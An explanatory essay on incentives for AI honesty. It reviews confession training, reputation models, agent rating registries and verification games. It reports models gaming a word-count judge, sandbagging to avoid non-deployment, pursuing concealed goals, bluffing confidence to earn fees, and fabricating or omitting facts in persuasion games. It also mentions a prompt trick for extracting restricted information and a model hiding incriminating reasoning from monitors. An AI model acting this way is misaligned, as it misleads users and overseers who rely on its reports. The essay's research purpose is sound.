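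The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length. As training went on, the judge missed more of the model's failures, but the model confessed to more of them, and by the end it admitted nearly all. In the chef example, the model confessed that it had added the labels and that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words. Even a judge that counts badly can check one sentence that a confession identifies.

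This supports the claim that a judge too weak to grade the answers can still grade the confessions well enough. However, the researchers did not repeat the experiment without confession training, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the separate reward. A word count is also unusually easy to check once someone points out the error.

### Admissions before and after training

In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Each test targeted a particular kind of misbehavior and was unlike the training tasks. Another model sorted the confessions into five groups. Confessions in the best group named the misbehavior and counted it as a failure to meet an objective. The rest mentioned it without counting it as a failure, said the model was unsure whether it had happened, didn't mention it, or denied it.

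When the model had misbehaved, training made full admissions more common and unsure confessions less common. Training made little difference when the model hadn't misbehaved, because it already tended to deny misbehavior or not mention it.

The researchers also tested for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, by telling the model that its developer would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. Full admissions appeared to become less common after training. When the researchers read the confessions, they found that most of the apparent misses were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the threshold.

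A commenter on a forum copy of the post by Barak, Wu and colleagues thought this deserved more concern. Experiments on o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had shown that its wrong answers depended on the threat in the prompt. Outsiders therefore knew the motive, which is rare, and the trained model seemed less likely to reveal it. The researchers agreed that confessions were better at eliciting what a model did than why it did it. They said that finding out why generally requires changing the prompt, for example by removing the threat, and seeing whether the behavior changes.

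This limitation matters for sycophancy, which is largely a question of why a model agreed. Unlike "I did not check the statute," which describes an action, "I agreed because you sounded sure" describes a cause. The tenant could test that cause more reliably by asking again without revealing her opinion.

General questions about a model's character are even less useful. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared how models behaved with how they answered questions about abstract descriptions of a situation. The correlation was only 0.04 when the researchers asked directly what the model would do, and the models almost always denied being sycophantic. Confessing is an easier task because it concerns an answer the model has just written.

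### How much an admission is worth

OpenAI reports that, averaged over its tests, the model broke its instructions and did not confess in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all answers, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports results from five tests for hallucination (making up facts). The model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%, falsely admitted a hallucination in 11%, and correctly reported none in 42.2%. These shares total 95.3%, and the table uses only those cases. Before reading the confession, a reader would put the chance of a hallucination in one of them at 44%.

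| Confession | Rate when the model hallucinated | Rate when it did not | Likelihood ratio for a hallucination | Chance of a hallucination afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits a hallucination | 93% | 21% | 4.5 | 78% |
| Admits none | 7% | 79% | 0.09 | 6% |

Here the model's report that it didn't hallucinate is stronger evidence than its admission that it did, because it seldom omits a hallucination but quite often admits one that didn't happen. This reverses the case of the sycophantic assistant, whose rare objections were the informative messages. False admissions are a reasonable result of removing the penalty for bad news, since that makes any admission easier, including a false one.

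The tests gave the model reasons to misbehave in its answers but little reason to lie in its confessions. The researchers found no deliberate omissions even before confession training. The training may therefore have made the confessions more thorough and more definite without making the model much more honest.

### Confessing under orders to conceal

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested a related method on a model that did have a reason to lie. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question and then said truthfully whether its answer was right. Half the answers were wrong. They then gave it long tasks with a goal it was told to keep secret, such as obtaining a user's email address while tutoring him.

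When asked directly, the original model always denied having a secret goal. The trained model almost always admitted it, and falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of the cases where it had none. Asking whether it had done anything harmful worked less well, partly because some of the goals were undesirable but not obviously harmful. The training did not reduce how often the model carried out its secret goal.

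As a side effect, the method taught one model to make mistakes as well as admit them. In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that after this training, the model gave wrong answers to 43% of the factual questions that GPT-4.1 had previously answered correctly.

Training GPT-4.1 on its own mistakes instead of invented ones kept its error rate at 11%, close to the untrained model's 9%, but the honesty mostly failed to carry over. In another test, each model was given a right or wrong answer and told to argue for it and conceal any mistake. The model trained on invented mistakes disowned wrong answers 48 percentage points more often than right ones. For the model trained on its own mistakes, the difference was 5 points, no better than without training.

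OpenAI's confessions are also about the model's own answers, so the same weakness could affect them. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI used reinforcement learning on a stronger model than GPT-4.1, the only model Chaurasia and colleagues tested.

### Faults that the model or the judge can't see

A model can't report a mistake it hasn't detected. OpenAI found that nearly all the missed confessions came from confusion, such as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its own error. This reassures a developer worried about deliberate deception but helps the tenant less. If her assistant mistakes the deadline for thirty days, its confession will list that deadline as correct. Scoring its stated confidence against outcomes addresses that kind of error more directly. The confession might still help by noting that she never said where she lives.

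The confession's fixed format is another limit. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might answer every question honestly but omit something nobody thought to ask about. They suggest that its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, is more likely to reveal such surprises.

The incentive argument also depends on the judge's accuracy. One commenter on the forum imagined a serious but subtle fault that the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing unaided (*d* = 0.001). If the model explains the fault, the judge has a 5% chance of misunderstanding and marking the explanation as wrong (*m* = 0.05). The model therefore does better to admit a minor flaw and leave out the serious one.

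The researchers replied that they were giving the judge more computing power and adding a heavy penalty for leaving out tampering or judgment calls. In this example, the penalty for a detected omission would have to exceed 49 times the ordinary reward. The bonus the commenter proposed for confessing the worst real fault would only have to be just over 5% of the ordinary reward. But if the judge sometimes believed invented faults, the bonus would also reward the model for inventing them.

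Another objection is that checking a confession that reports no faults can be as hard as checking the answer. If a judge can compare a confession only with what a human observer would conclude, a confession that repeats the observer's mistake gets full marks. Approval training has the same problem with its raters. The researchers argue that a model which can't perfectly predict what the judge will catch is safer admitting its faults. That is true only if the judge catches omissions often enough, or the penalty for them is large enough.

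A capable enough model might also recognize that it is no longer in training. The researchers hope that honest confession will be a reflex by then, like always typing an exclamation mark after the word "apple". In the terms used earlier, they want the confession to come from a rule even if the answer comes from a player. They concede that such a player might add misleading material to the conversation before the confession begins, and that they don't yet know how to prevent this.

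### What reaches the user

The tenant probably can't request a confession herself. One forum commenter had repeatedly extracted restricted information from models by asking for it in a similar format and pretending that no user would see it. The researchers said a deployed model should therefore accept confession requests only from system messages, which operators write.

She could still benefit without seeing the confession. VentureBeat describes how an operator could use it to reject an answer automatically or send it to a person for review. Suppose 5% of 1,000 answers contain a fault and the rates from the hallucination tests apply. The operator would hold back 47 of the 50 faulty answers, along with 196 good ones. About 3 of the 757 answers that reached users would be faulty, so the share of faulty answers would fall from 5% to about 0.5%. But the operator would have to review nearly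 a quarter of all answers, and four out of five of those would be fine.

It is unclear whether any operator does this. In the January forum discussion, the researchers said confessions needed more study before deployment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring of the model's actions and chain of thought but does not mention confessions. It also reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and calls for auditing methods that go beyond reading it. Confessions could be one such method, since OpenAI found they worked even when the model answered without a chain of thought.

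A separate reward for admitting faults is still needed. Two weeks after Astra's release, Constantin (2026) reported in *“Not solved”* that OpenAI had disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data.

ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions may become less reliable if developers use them to train misbehavior away, because this would favor models that conceal their faults as well as models that have none. It is safer for an operator to use confessions to filter answers, as long as the filter's decisions don't feed back into training. If the developer later rewarded the model for each answer that reached a user, admitting a fault would again lower the model's reward, and the interest gap would return.

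## Reputation when the same model is used again

The tenant will probably use her assistant again. If it tells her it is certain about the thirty days and she later learns that her state allows only fourteen, she may stop relying on it, and its developer may lose a customer. So even when an assurance takes no effort to give, a speaker whom the listener will consult again has something to lose by giving a false one.

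In the classic account, Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), a listener who is unsure of a speaker's motives comes to trust the speaker if they consistently provide accurate and valuable information. Long-term arrangements can therefore work without binding contracts. But the speaker sometimes gains more by exploiting that trust. Suppose an adviser earns 1 from each future consultation and gets a single chance to gain 5 from a lie that would end the relationship. The lie isn't worth it with ten consultations still to come, but it is with only three. A lie that gained 15 would be worth it in either case. A clean record can therefore come from an honest adviser or from a dishonest one who hasn't yet had a good enough reason to lie.

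### When concern for reputation distorts advice

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) showed that concern for reputation can lead even honest advisers to give advice they don't believe. In its main example, a social scientist who is not racist has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. If she says so, the policy maker will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other matters. She may therefore recommend affirmative action against her own judgment.

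The same can happen with flattery. Suppose the tenant's claim is equally likely to be true or false, and an adviser's information about it is right 80% of the time. She thinks the adviser is equally likely to be honest or a flatterer who always agrees. If honest advisers report what they find, agreement raises the probability that her claim is true from 0.50 to 0.60. If she were 90% sure the adviser was honest, agreement would raise it to 0.75. An honest adviser who cares only about the quality of her decisions therefore wants a good reputation, because it gives later advice more weight.

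Agreeing damages that reputation even when the agreement is correct. Flatterers agree more often than honest advisers do, so her belief that the adviser is honest falls from 50% to 44% if the claim turns out to be true, and to 17% if it turns out to be false. Even a wrong objection raises it to 100%, because a flatterer never objects. An honest adviser who cares enough about future consultations therefore has a reason to object to claims that she believes. Once listeners expect this, objections lose their value too. Morris proved that when an honest adviser cares enough about reputation relative to the current decision, the only remaining equilibrium is babbling, in which advice carries no information.

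In Morris's model, concern for reputation also leads biased advisers to lie less and helps the listener learn whom to trust. These benefits may or may not outweigh the loss of honest advice. A developer trying to lose a reputation for sycophancy would be similarly tempted to train an assistant that objects too often.

An adviser may instead want to look well informed. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, study an expert whose client compares each report with what happened and then revises her opinion of the expert's ability. Even with this check, the expert will often do better by saying what the client already expects than by reporting honestly.

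Suppose the tenant's claim has a 75% chance of being true, and the expert's information is right 70% of the time. The chance rises to 88% if that information favors the claim and falls to 56% if it doesn't. Even at 56%, "true" is more likely to prove right than "false", so an expert who wants to be right says "true" in both cases. The tenant learns nothing from the answer, and her estimate stays at 75%. If she needs an 80% chance before she relies on a claim, she will look up the law every time, although an honest report would sometimes have made that unnecessary. In this simple case, the expert is honest only if the initial chance lies between the expert's error rate (30%) and accuracy rate (70%).

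Ottaviani and Sørensen find that when the expert has more detailed information, full honesty is impossible except in special cases. In their main examples, the expert shifts reports toward the expected answer, because the client is likely to blame a surprising one on poor information. Consulting several experts doesn't remove the problem. If their information is independent, each one faces the same incentives as an expert working alone, even when they care about how they compare with one another. A Brier score would have led the expert to state 56%, so comparing reports with outcomes is useful only with the right reward.

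### Paying for delegation

In Arghal and colleagues' Confidence Game, the user has to judge both a model's honesty and its ability from the same few outcomes. Suppose a letter that persuades the tenant's landlord to return her deposit is worth 10 to her. If she writes it herself, it always succeeds but takes effort worth 4, so she nets 6. If she delegates it to the assistant, she pays a fee of 1 whether or not the letter succeeds. If the assistant's letter succeeds with probability *p*, delegating is worth 10*p* − 1 on average, which is more than 6 when *p* is above 0.7. For a task worth *r*, with effort *e* and fee *c*, delegating is better when *p* is above 1 − (*e* − *c*)/*r*.

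Before she decides, the assistant learns whether the task is easy or hard for it, and reports high or low confidence. An honest assistant reports the truth. A strategic one reports whatever will earn it the most in fees over two rounds. Abler assistants find more tasks easy. The tenant doesn't know which kind she has, and she sees whether the assistant would have succeeded only if she delegates. (Few assistants charge by the letter, but a developer that wants people to keep using its product has a similar interest.)

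Now suppose the assistant succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and the tenant believes that every report is honest. If it reports high confidence and the letter fails, she will assume that this was one of the 10% of easy tasks that fail. She learns nothing about the assistant's honesty or ability, since she already believes that the task was easy. A strategic assistant could therefore bluff on every hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation, because reputation can restrain bluffing only if the user already suspects it. Arghal and colleagues prove that strategic agents never report honestly in equilibrium, in either round, when their reports affect what they earn.

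### Robust, fragile and exposed reputations

The amount of restraint depends on how much the user trusts the agent at the start. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the tenant knows that half of all tasks are easy for the assistant and is unsure only about its honesty. In the last round, a strategic assistant always claims high confidence, because its reputation no longer matters. The tenant will act on that claim only if it is at least twice as likely to come from an easy task as from a bluff on a hard one, since the average chance of success is then at least 0.7. This requires her to be at least 50% sure that the assistant is honest. If she is less sure, she ignores its reports and writes her own letters.

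The middle columns of the table show her belief after she delegates in the first round, assuming that every strategic assistant bluffs on every hard task. Even a success lowers her trust slightly, because strategic assistants claim high confidence more often than honest ones.

| Initial belief that the assistant is honest | After a success | After a failure | Region | Hard tasks on which a patient strategic assistant bluffs |
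|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 48% | 13% | Exposed | 3% |
| 60% | 53% | 16% | Fragile | 7% |
| 80% | 75% | 33% | Fragile | 43% |
| 90% | 87% | 53% | Robust | 100% |

A robust reputation survives a failure, so a strategic assistant loses nothing by bluffing and does so on every hard task. With a fragile reputation, it loses the next fee if it bluffs and then fails. Hard tasks fail 70% of the time, so it still bluffs every time if the current fee is worth more to it than 70% of the next one. An exposed reputation is so weak that the tenant stops trusting the assistant after any bluff, even a successful one, so the assistant bluffs every time only if the current fee is worth more to it than the next.

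The last column shows what a patient assistant does, one that values the current fee at less than 70% of the next. Unless its reputation is robust, it loses too much by bluffing every time. But it can't always be honest either, because the tenant would then attribute failures to bad luck, and bluffing would again go unpunished. In equilibrium, it bluffs just often enough that one failure lowers the tenant's belief to exactly 50%, where she might or might not forgive it.

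A strategic assistant bluffs more when the user trusts it more, because she is more willing to blame a failure on bad luck. Greater patience doesn't change how often the assistant bluffs in the fragile region once it is below the 70% threshold, only how often the user forgives a failure. A user who lowers her guard after years of good service gives a strategic assistant more room to mislead her.

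A strategic assistant could also understate its confidence. If the tenant then keeps the task, she sees no outcome that could count against the assistant. But the assistant loses the fee, so understating its confidence on an easy task benefits it only if she treats a low report at least as favorably as a high one. She is unlikely to do so, because honest assistants report high confidence on every easy task. Arghal and colleagues show that strategic agents can reverse the meaning of the reports only when the user thinks honest agents are a minority. If she thinks 40% of agents are honest, for example, strategic agents would have to claim high confidence at least 67 percentage points more often on hard tasks than on easy ones. Users have little reason to expect this from an assistant they trust.

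### What a model did when reputation mattered

To test the theory, the researchers gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. They told the model that it was able and strategic, and gave it the user's level of trust, the weight to put on each of the two rounds, and its chance of success on the task, which was either 85% or 15%. They collected about 4,000 replies across 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on the current fee.

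The model reported high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and 56% of the hard ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. If half the tasks were easy, a report of high confidence would mean roughly a 60% chance of success. That was also the user's threshold in this experiment, so the report would leave her almost indifferent between delegating and doing the work herself. A report of low confidence was far more informative, because the model gave one on 44% of hard tasks and only 2% of easy ones.

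The model bluffed on 72% of hard tasks in cases where the theory predicts a bluff on every one. The payoffs it said it expected help to explain the difference. On average, it put the chance that the user would delegate after a high report at 68%, when she was certain to do so. It expected less than half of the next fee when its reputation would have survived any outcome. This also explains why, even in those cases, it became more willing to bluff when the current fee mattered more. It held back because it underestimated how much the user trusted it, so a model that predicted users better might bluff more.

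These results depend on the prompt, which assigned the model its payoff and told it that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth. The researchers also tried four other ways of asking for the report, which produced bluffs on 62% to 86% of hard tasks, so 56% is the lowest of the five rates. None of them is an estimate of how often a deployed assistant bluffs.

In a second experiment, the researchers didn't tell the model its chance of success. It answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and stated its confidence from 0 to 1, once when asked plainly and once inside the game. Discrimination in this table is its average confidence in right answers minus its average confidence in wrong ones, not AUROC.

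| Measure | Asked plainly | Inside the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers that were right | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Discrimination | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when confidence was at least 0.9 | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled. Accuracy fell by 0.06, which contributed more to the increase than the rise of about 0.04 in stated confidence. The researchers don't know why accuracy fell. It also fell when they shortened the game prompt, removed the limit on reply length, or removed the instruction to reason about the user.

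The loss of discrimination is more direct evidence that the incentive changed what the model's confidence meant. A stated confidence of at least 0.9 had a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 when the researchers asked plainly and 1.4 inside the game. The stated confidence in these replies averaged about 0.98 in both cases, so a user could not have noticed the change from the number itself.

### What skepticism can recover

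A user who knows that an agent bluffs can discount its claims, but she can't recover information that the claims no longer contain. In the earlier example of the tenant's letters, suppose that half the tasks are easy. With an honest assistant, she would get 8 on each easy letter she delegated and 6 on each hard one she wrote herself. Her average would be 7, which is 1 more than if she wrote every letter herself.

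Suppose the assistant is instead strategic and bluffs on 56% of hard tasks. If the tenant takes its word, she gets only 2 on each task where it bluffs, and her average falls to 5.88, slightly worse than having no assistant. If she knows exactly how often it bluffs, she works out that a high report means only a 68% chance of success, just below her threshold. She then writes every letter herself and averages 6, which is 0.12 more per letter than if she took its word, but she misses the potential gain of 1.

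Arghal and colleagues did this calculation over two rounds for all the situations in their first experiment, with a mixture of honest and strategic agents. A user who took every report at face value lost 68% of what she could have gained from honest agents. Of this loss, 71% came from missing information, which even a user who knew the reporting rule perfectly could not recover. Knowing the rule would therefore recover only about 20% of the potential gain.

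Skepticism helped least when the user had good reason to trust the agents. The unrecoverable share of the loss rose from 59% when one agent in ten was honest to 95% when nine in ten were. With so many honest agents, even a well-informed user would usually act on a high report, and she couldn't tell the few bluffs from the honest reports.

The agents' ability made up for some of their dishonesty. When every agent was strategic, a trusting user was better off with no agent unless at least 64% of the agents were able. Her loss was 562% of the potential gain when no agents were able and 36% when all were. When more than 73% were able, she did better than a user who knew about the bluffing but underestimated the agents' ability. Knowing that assistants exaggerate is therefore of limited use to someone who doesn't also know how able they are.

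The researchers measured only the first round of play. They assumed that strategic agents always claim high confidence in the second round, where about two-thirds of the trusting user's loss occurs. They also applied an able agent's measured bluffing rate to less able agents, although those agents bluffed 11 percentage points less often in a smaller test. Both choices affect the 68% figure.

The theory also simplifies by having only two rounds and two possible reports, although the last round can stand for everything the agent might still earn. It assumes that the user never delegates a task just to find out how reliable the agent is. A real user might try an assistant on a few letters that don't matter much, and would then catch some bluffs early.

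These results seem to conflict with those of Hasani Balyani and colleagues, whose models revealed nearly everything by stating the truth plus a constant. The results probably differ because the prompts rewarded different things. Those models had a target only slightly above the truth, so they gained nothing by giving the same number to good and bad cases. An agent that collects a fee whenever the user delegates benefits when every task looks good. With only two possible reports, a bluff is also identical to an honest claim, so the user can't recover the truth by subtracting a constant. In the mathematics experiment, the model could report any number between 0 and 1, yet 56% of its reports inside the game were exactly 1. The studies also tested different models, which could explain part of the gap.

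### Who holds the reputation

The Confidence Game rests on two assumptions. The first is that the agent's honesty and ability stay the same in both rounds. The second is that the user remembers what happened or, in an equivalent version, that many users share the same public information. Neither assumption holds for an ordinary assistant.

Developers change their models, sometimes without notice, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. Suppose the tenant is 95% sure that her assistant is reliable when the developer replaces the model behind it. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that the new version is different enough to be equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, her confidence should drop to about 82% before it answers anything. Her experience with the old version is evidence about the new one only to the extent that the two are similar.

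Her own experience also accumulates slowly. Suppose an assistant's "I'm certain" is right either 95% or 80% of the time, and she has no idea which. Even if she has the better assistant, she will need roughly 30 checked answers before she can expect to be 95% sure of it. At one legal question a month, that takes two and a half years, and the developer will probably have replaced the model by then. A thousand such users who pooled their results would have enough answers in a day. But users usually don't see each other's results, and some mistakes go unnoticed. If the landlord returns the deposit in ten days, the tenant won't find out that the assistant had the deadline wrong.

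The developer is the party with something to lose. A model's weights don't change when a disappointed user leaves, so lost trust can make the model more honest only if the developer notices and retrains it. A developer that plans to sell later versions under the same name has a reason to retrain, as long as users can tell which assurances were false. It has less reason if its customers judge an assistant by how much they enjoy its replies. A developer that is about to withdraw a product, or badly needs revenue this quarter, also has less reason to protect its reputation, like Sobel's adviser with few consultations left.

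### Shared records and fake reviews

If users published their results in one place, each could learn from the others. In 2026, a standard called ERC-8004 put this idea into practice for AI agents that hire and pay one another. It creates registries on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that anyone can read. One registry gives each agent an identity, and another collects feedback from its clients. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that these markets had more than 550,000 registered identities by October. The paper proposes limiting how much clients can lose instead of relying on feedback scores.

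In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and feedback record on three blockchains from the launch of the registries until May 13, 2026. They found about 173,000 registered agents and more than 150,000 feedback records. Many of the registrations were only placeholders. Between 3% and 15% of the agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed at least one working address for their service.

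The feedback was hardly better. The registry accepts a rating from any account except the agent's registered owner or operator, and it doesn't require evidence that the reviewer ever used the agent. An owner can get around the restriction by rating the agent from a new account.

| Blockchain | Feedback with no proof of payment or link to a task | Reviewers flagged as coordinated | Rated agents left with no feedback once flagged reviews are removed | Median cost of moving a score past 90 |
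|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 98.7% | 73.5% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 100.0% | 59.2% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| Base | 99.3% | 90.6% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as coordinated if the first money in their accounts came from a common source. This alone doesn't prove that one person was behind the accounts, but the largest groups also reviewed many agents in turn, giving the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent clients. The reviews lack evidence even if this method is unreliable, because the researchers separately found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of payment that agents usually accept.

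A good rating in these registries has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because an unreliable agent's owner can buy one as easily as a reliable agent's owner. On Base, the median agent had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times the cost of changing its score.

The way users combine the ratings makes manipulation easier. The registry's summary is a simple average, and it places almost no limit on the size of a rating. The most frequently rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One new rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but the median agent has so few ratings that one perfect score would still raise it above 90.

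Even honest ratings are hard to combine because reviewers use the same field for different things. Some enter a score out of 5, some a score out of 100 and some the agent's revenue in dollars. The standard's designers deliberately left the field open and expected others to build services to filter reviewers and interpret the labels. Xiong and colleagues found that the systems meant to rate the reviewers did not yet exist.

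They recommend fixed scales for each kind of rating, a median or trimmed average instead of a simple average, and a limit on each reviewer's influence. On Base, a single reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times. They would also give more weight to reviewers who can show evidence of a real transaction. This would make fake reviews more expensive, but perhaps only slightly, since an agent's owner could pay it from a second account and get most of the money back.

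A more basic problem is that the ratings belong to an identity rather than to the model behind it. An agent's owner can sell that identity, and can change the file clients use to find the service. A buyer could therefore acquire a good record and put a worse model behind it, much as a developer can replace the model behind a familiar name. Clients could learn about the agent they are about to hire only if a registry recorded which version of the model did each job.

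## Evidence the user can check and published error rates

The tenant can learn from a record of past answers how often an assistant like hers has been right. She can also ask for evidence about this particular answer, such as the section of her state's law that sets the deadline. The assistant can type "Section 12 gives the landlord fourteen days" as easily as "I'm certain", whether or not the section exists. But the claim isn't cheap talk, because she can look up Section 12, and an assistant that invents a section runs a risk of being caught that it doesn't run by saying "I'm certain".

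### Why silence becomes suspicious

Two papers from 1981, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, showed how much this can change when sellers can prove how good their product is. A seller may withhold the proof but can't forge it.

Suppose the assistant searches for sources before answering, and what it finds determines the probability *t* that its answer is right. Every value of *t* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The assistant's goal is for the tenant to rely on the answer as much as possible. It can show her what it found, or show nothing and write "I'm certain". If she learned nothing from missing evidence, she would estimate *t* at 0.50. An assistant with a higher *t* would then do better to show its evidence, so only those below 0.50 would show nothing, and their average *t* is 0.25. Once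 she lowers her estimate to 0.25, those between 0.25 and 0.50 do better to show their evidence too, and the average of the rest falls to 0.125. This unraveling continues until every assistant shows its evidence, except one whose answer is certain to be wrong.

When the user can check the evidence, an assistant that always aims for more reliance reveals everything, because she assumes the worst about whatever it withholds. With cheap talk, nothing the same assistant said could help her decide.

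Unraveling stops early if showing evidence takes effort. If that effort is as bad for the assistant as losing 0.10 in reliance, assistants with *t* below 0.20 stay silent, since the tenant will estimate a silent assistant's *t* at 0.10 anyway. With language models, the reader usually has more of the work, because she has to open the source and read it. If she never does, an invented section persuades her as well as a real one, and the claim is cheap talk again.

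Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) considers another obstacle, which is that the evidence may not exist. Let *q* be the probability that the assistant finds nothing, in which case its answer has an average chance of 0.50. An assistant that does find evidence hides it if *t* is below some cut *x*. Silence then comes from a share *q* with no evidence and a share (1 − *q*)*x* with weak evidence, whose average is *x*/2. An assistant exactly at the cut must do equally well by showing and by hiding, so *x* equals the average over all silent replies:

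*x* = [*q*/2 + (1 − *q*)*x*²/2] / [*q* + (1 − *q*)*x*]

The solution is *x* = √*q*/(1 + √*q*). If the assistant finds nothing a quarter of the time (*q* = 1/4), *x* is 1/3. Half of its replies then contain no evidence, and in half of those the assistant is hiding weak evidence. Even if it finds nothing only 1% of the time, it can safely hide any evidence below 0.09.

The tenant should be suspicious if an assistant gives no source, because her question almost certainly has a written answer somewhere. No source could have settled who was right in the other woman's argument with her sister, so the lack of one there is no reason for suspicion.

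Listeners may also be too trusting for the argument to work. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which senders showed favorable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers were not skeptical enough about what they hadn't seen. A user may not know that something is missing, as with the assistant that misled people by selecting among true facts.

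### How often a claim needs checking

Grossman and Milgrom assume that nobody can forge evidence, but a language model can invent a statute. What restrains it is the chance that someone will look. Suppose a false claim brings the assistant a gain *G* if the tenant believes it and a penalty *P* if she catches it, while honesty brings nothing. If she checks a share *r* of its claims, a false one brings (1 − *r*)*G* − *rP* on average. This is no better than honesty when

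*r* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *P*)

With *G* = 1 and *P* = 9, she needs to check only 10% of the claims. With *P* = 1, she would have to check half of them, and with no penalty, all of them. The 10% rate also assumes that checking a false claim always exposes it. If checks expose only half of the false claims they cover, she needs to check 20%.

Checking 10% of claims deters the assistant only from making claims it knows to be false. If a claim has a chance *p* of being true, the assistant's average gain from making it is *G* − (1 − *p*)*r*(*G* + *P*). With these numbers, that equals *p*, so even a claim with a 5% chance of being true is worth making. To deter every claim with less than an 80% chance of being true, the tenant would have to check half of all claims.

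She also has to keep checking after the assistant has become honest. If she decides case by case, she will stop, because checking an honest assistant wastes her time, and the assistant will again gain by lying. As before, relying on a right answer saves her an hour and relying on a wrong one loses her four, so she is indifferent about checking when 20% of the claims are false. If more than 20% would be false without any checks, a strategic assistant will end up making 20% of its claims false. Raising *P* from 9 to 99 would then reduce how often she checks from 10% to 1%, but the assistant would lie just as often. She can avoid this problem by fixing the checking rate in advance.

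A developer can do that in training by having a program or a human grader look up a random sample of the sources a model cites and deduct points for any that don't exist. *G* is then the extra approval raters give a well-sourced answer. A developer that checks only 2% of claims needs a penalty of 49 times that gain. If honest mistakes also risk such a heavy penalty, the model may learn to avoid checkable claims altogether.

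After training, outside auditors can check a model's claims, and disappointed users can leave. The developer bears the penalty in either case, as it does when it loses its reputation.

### Mixing claims that can and can't be checked

Most real messages mix claims the recipient can check with claims that are hard to check. A used-car seller can say that the service record is complete, which a buyer can confirm, and that the ride is comfortable, which is hard to confirm. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces a game called MixTalk to study how language models handle this mixture.

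One model, the sender, knows 12 facts (24 in a larger version of the game) about a car, a job applicant or a medical insurance claim. Half of the facts can be checked. The sender chooses which facts to make claims about, incurs a small penalty for each claim, and adds a short persuasive statement. A second model, the receiver, can make two to four checks in the smaller game and three to eight in the larger one. Each check carries a penalty, and some are unreliable. The receiver then estimates all the facts, including those the sender left out. The sender's reward depends on the receiver estimating some facts accurately and giving high estimates for others. If a perfectly reliable check contradicts any of the sender's claims, the sender loses its entire persuasion reward for that round.

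Five models played both roles against one another: Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5-mini, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers scored each sender on fabrication (misstating checkable facts), exaggeration (misstating uncheckable facts) and omission, giving more weight to more important facts.

In the smaller game, Grok scored 0.20 for fabrication and 0.38 for exaggeration, Kimi 0.20 and 0.29, and GPT-5-mini 0.04 and 0.21. All three were thus more dishonest where the receiver couldn't check. GPT-4.1-mini scored zero on both, and its honesty lowered its payoff only slightly. As a sender, it averaged 0.46 over both games, compared with 0.52 for Grok and Kimi.

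A sender that inflates one fact gains only a fraction of the reward it loses if caught, so by the formula above, occasional reliable checks should have deterred fabrication. Grok and Kimi may have fabricated anyway because unreliable checks carry no such penalty, or because they misjudged the risk. In the larger game, the two fabricated about equally often, but receivers caught Kimi far more often, and its performance suffered.

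To isolate the effect of checking, the researchers had Grok send messages to GPT-5-mini under two other sets of rules. With no checks and no cost for making claims, Grok's fabrication and exaggeration rose sharply. When GPT-5-mini automatically saw the truth about every fact Grok mentioned, fabrication nearly disappeared, but Grok began to leave out unfavorable facts. GPT-5-mini's estimates were most accurate with these automatic checks and least accurate with no checks. The test covered only one pair of models, and the first change removed checks and costs together, so their effects can't be separated. The prompt also told senders to maximize their payoff through persuasion, so the scores don't measure how often an assistant would lie without that instruction.

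On average, receivers barely lowered their estimates of omitted facts, although the unraveling argument implies they should have assumed the worst. In the larger game, Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini estimated omitted facts at almost exactly the level they would have expected before hearing anything. This may have been partly reasonable, because a sender might omit a favorable fact to avoid the payoff deduction for claiming it. Receivers were more pessimistic toward Gemini, which omitted the most facts and had the lowest average payoff of the five models as a sender.

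More checking did not guarantee better estimates. GPT-4.1-mini spent more than twice as much on checks as any other receiver, but its estimates were no more accurate. The researchers gave Grok a summary of how often the most successful receivers had checked each kind of claim, and told it to limit its spending. In the larger game, its checking costs fell by 19% and it remained about as accurate.

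### Evidence and the appearance of evidence

The persuasive statements in MixTalk did little to help receivers tell honest senders from dishonest ones. Another model rated how convincing the statements were on a scale from 0 to 5. In the larger game, GPT-4.1-mini, which never misstated a fact, scored 3.98, and Grok, which often misstated facts, scored 3.99.

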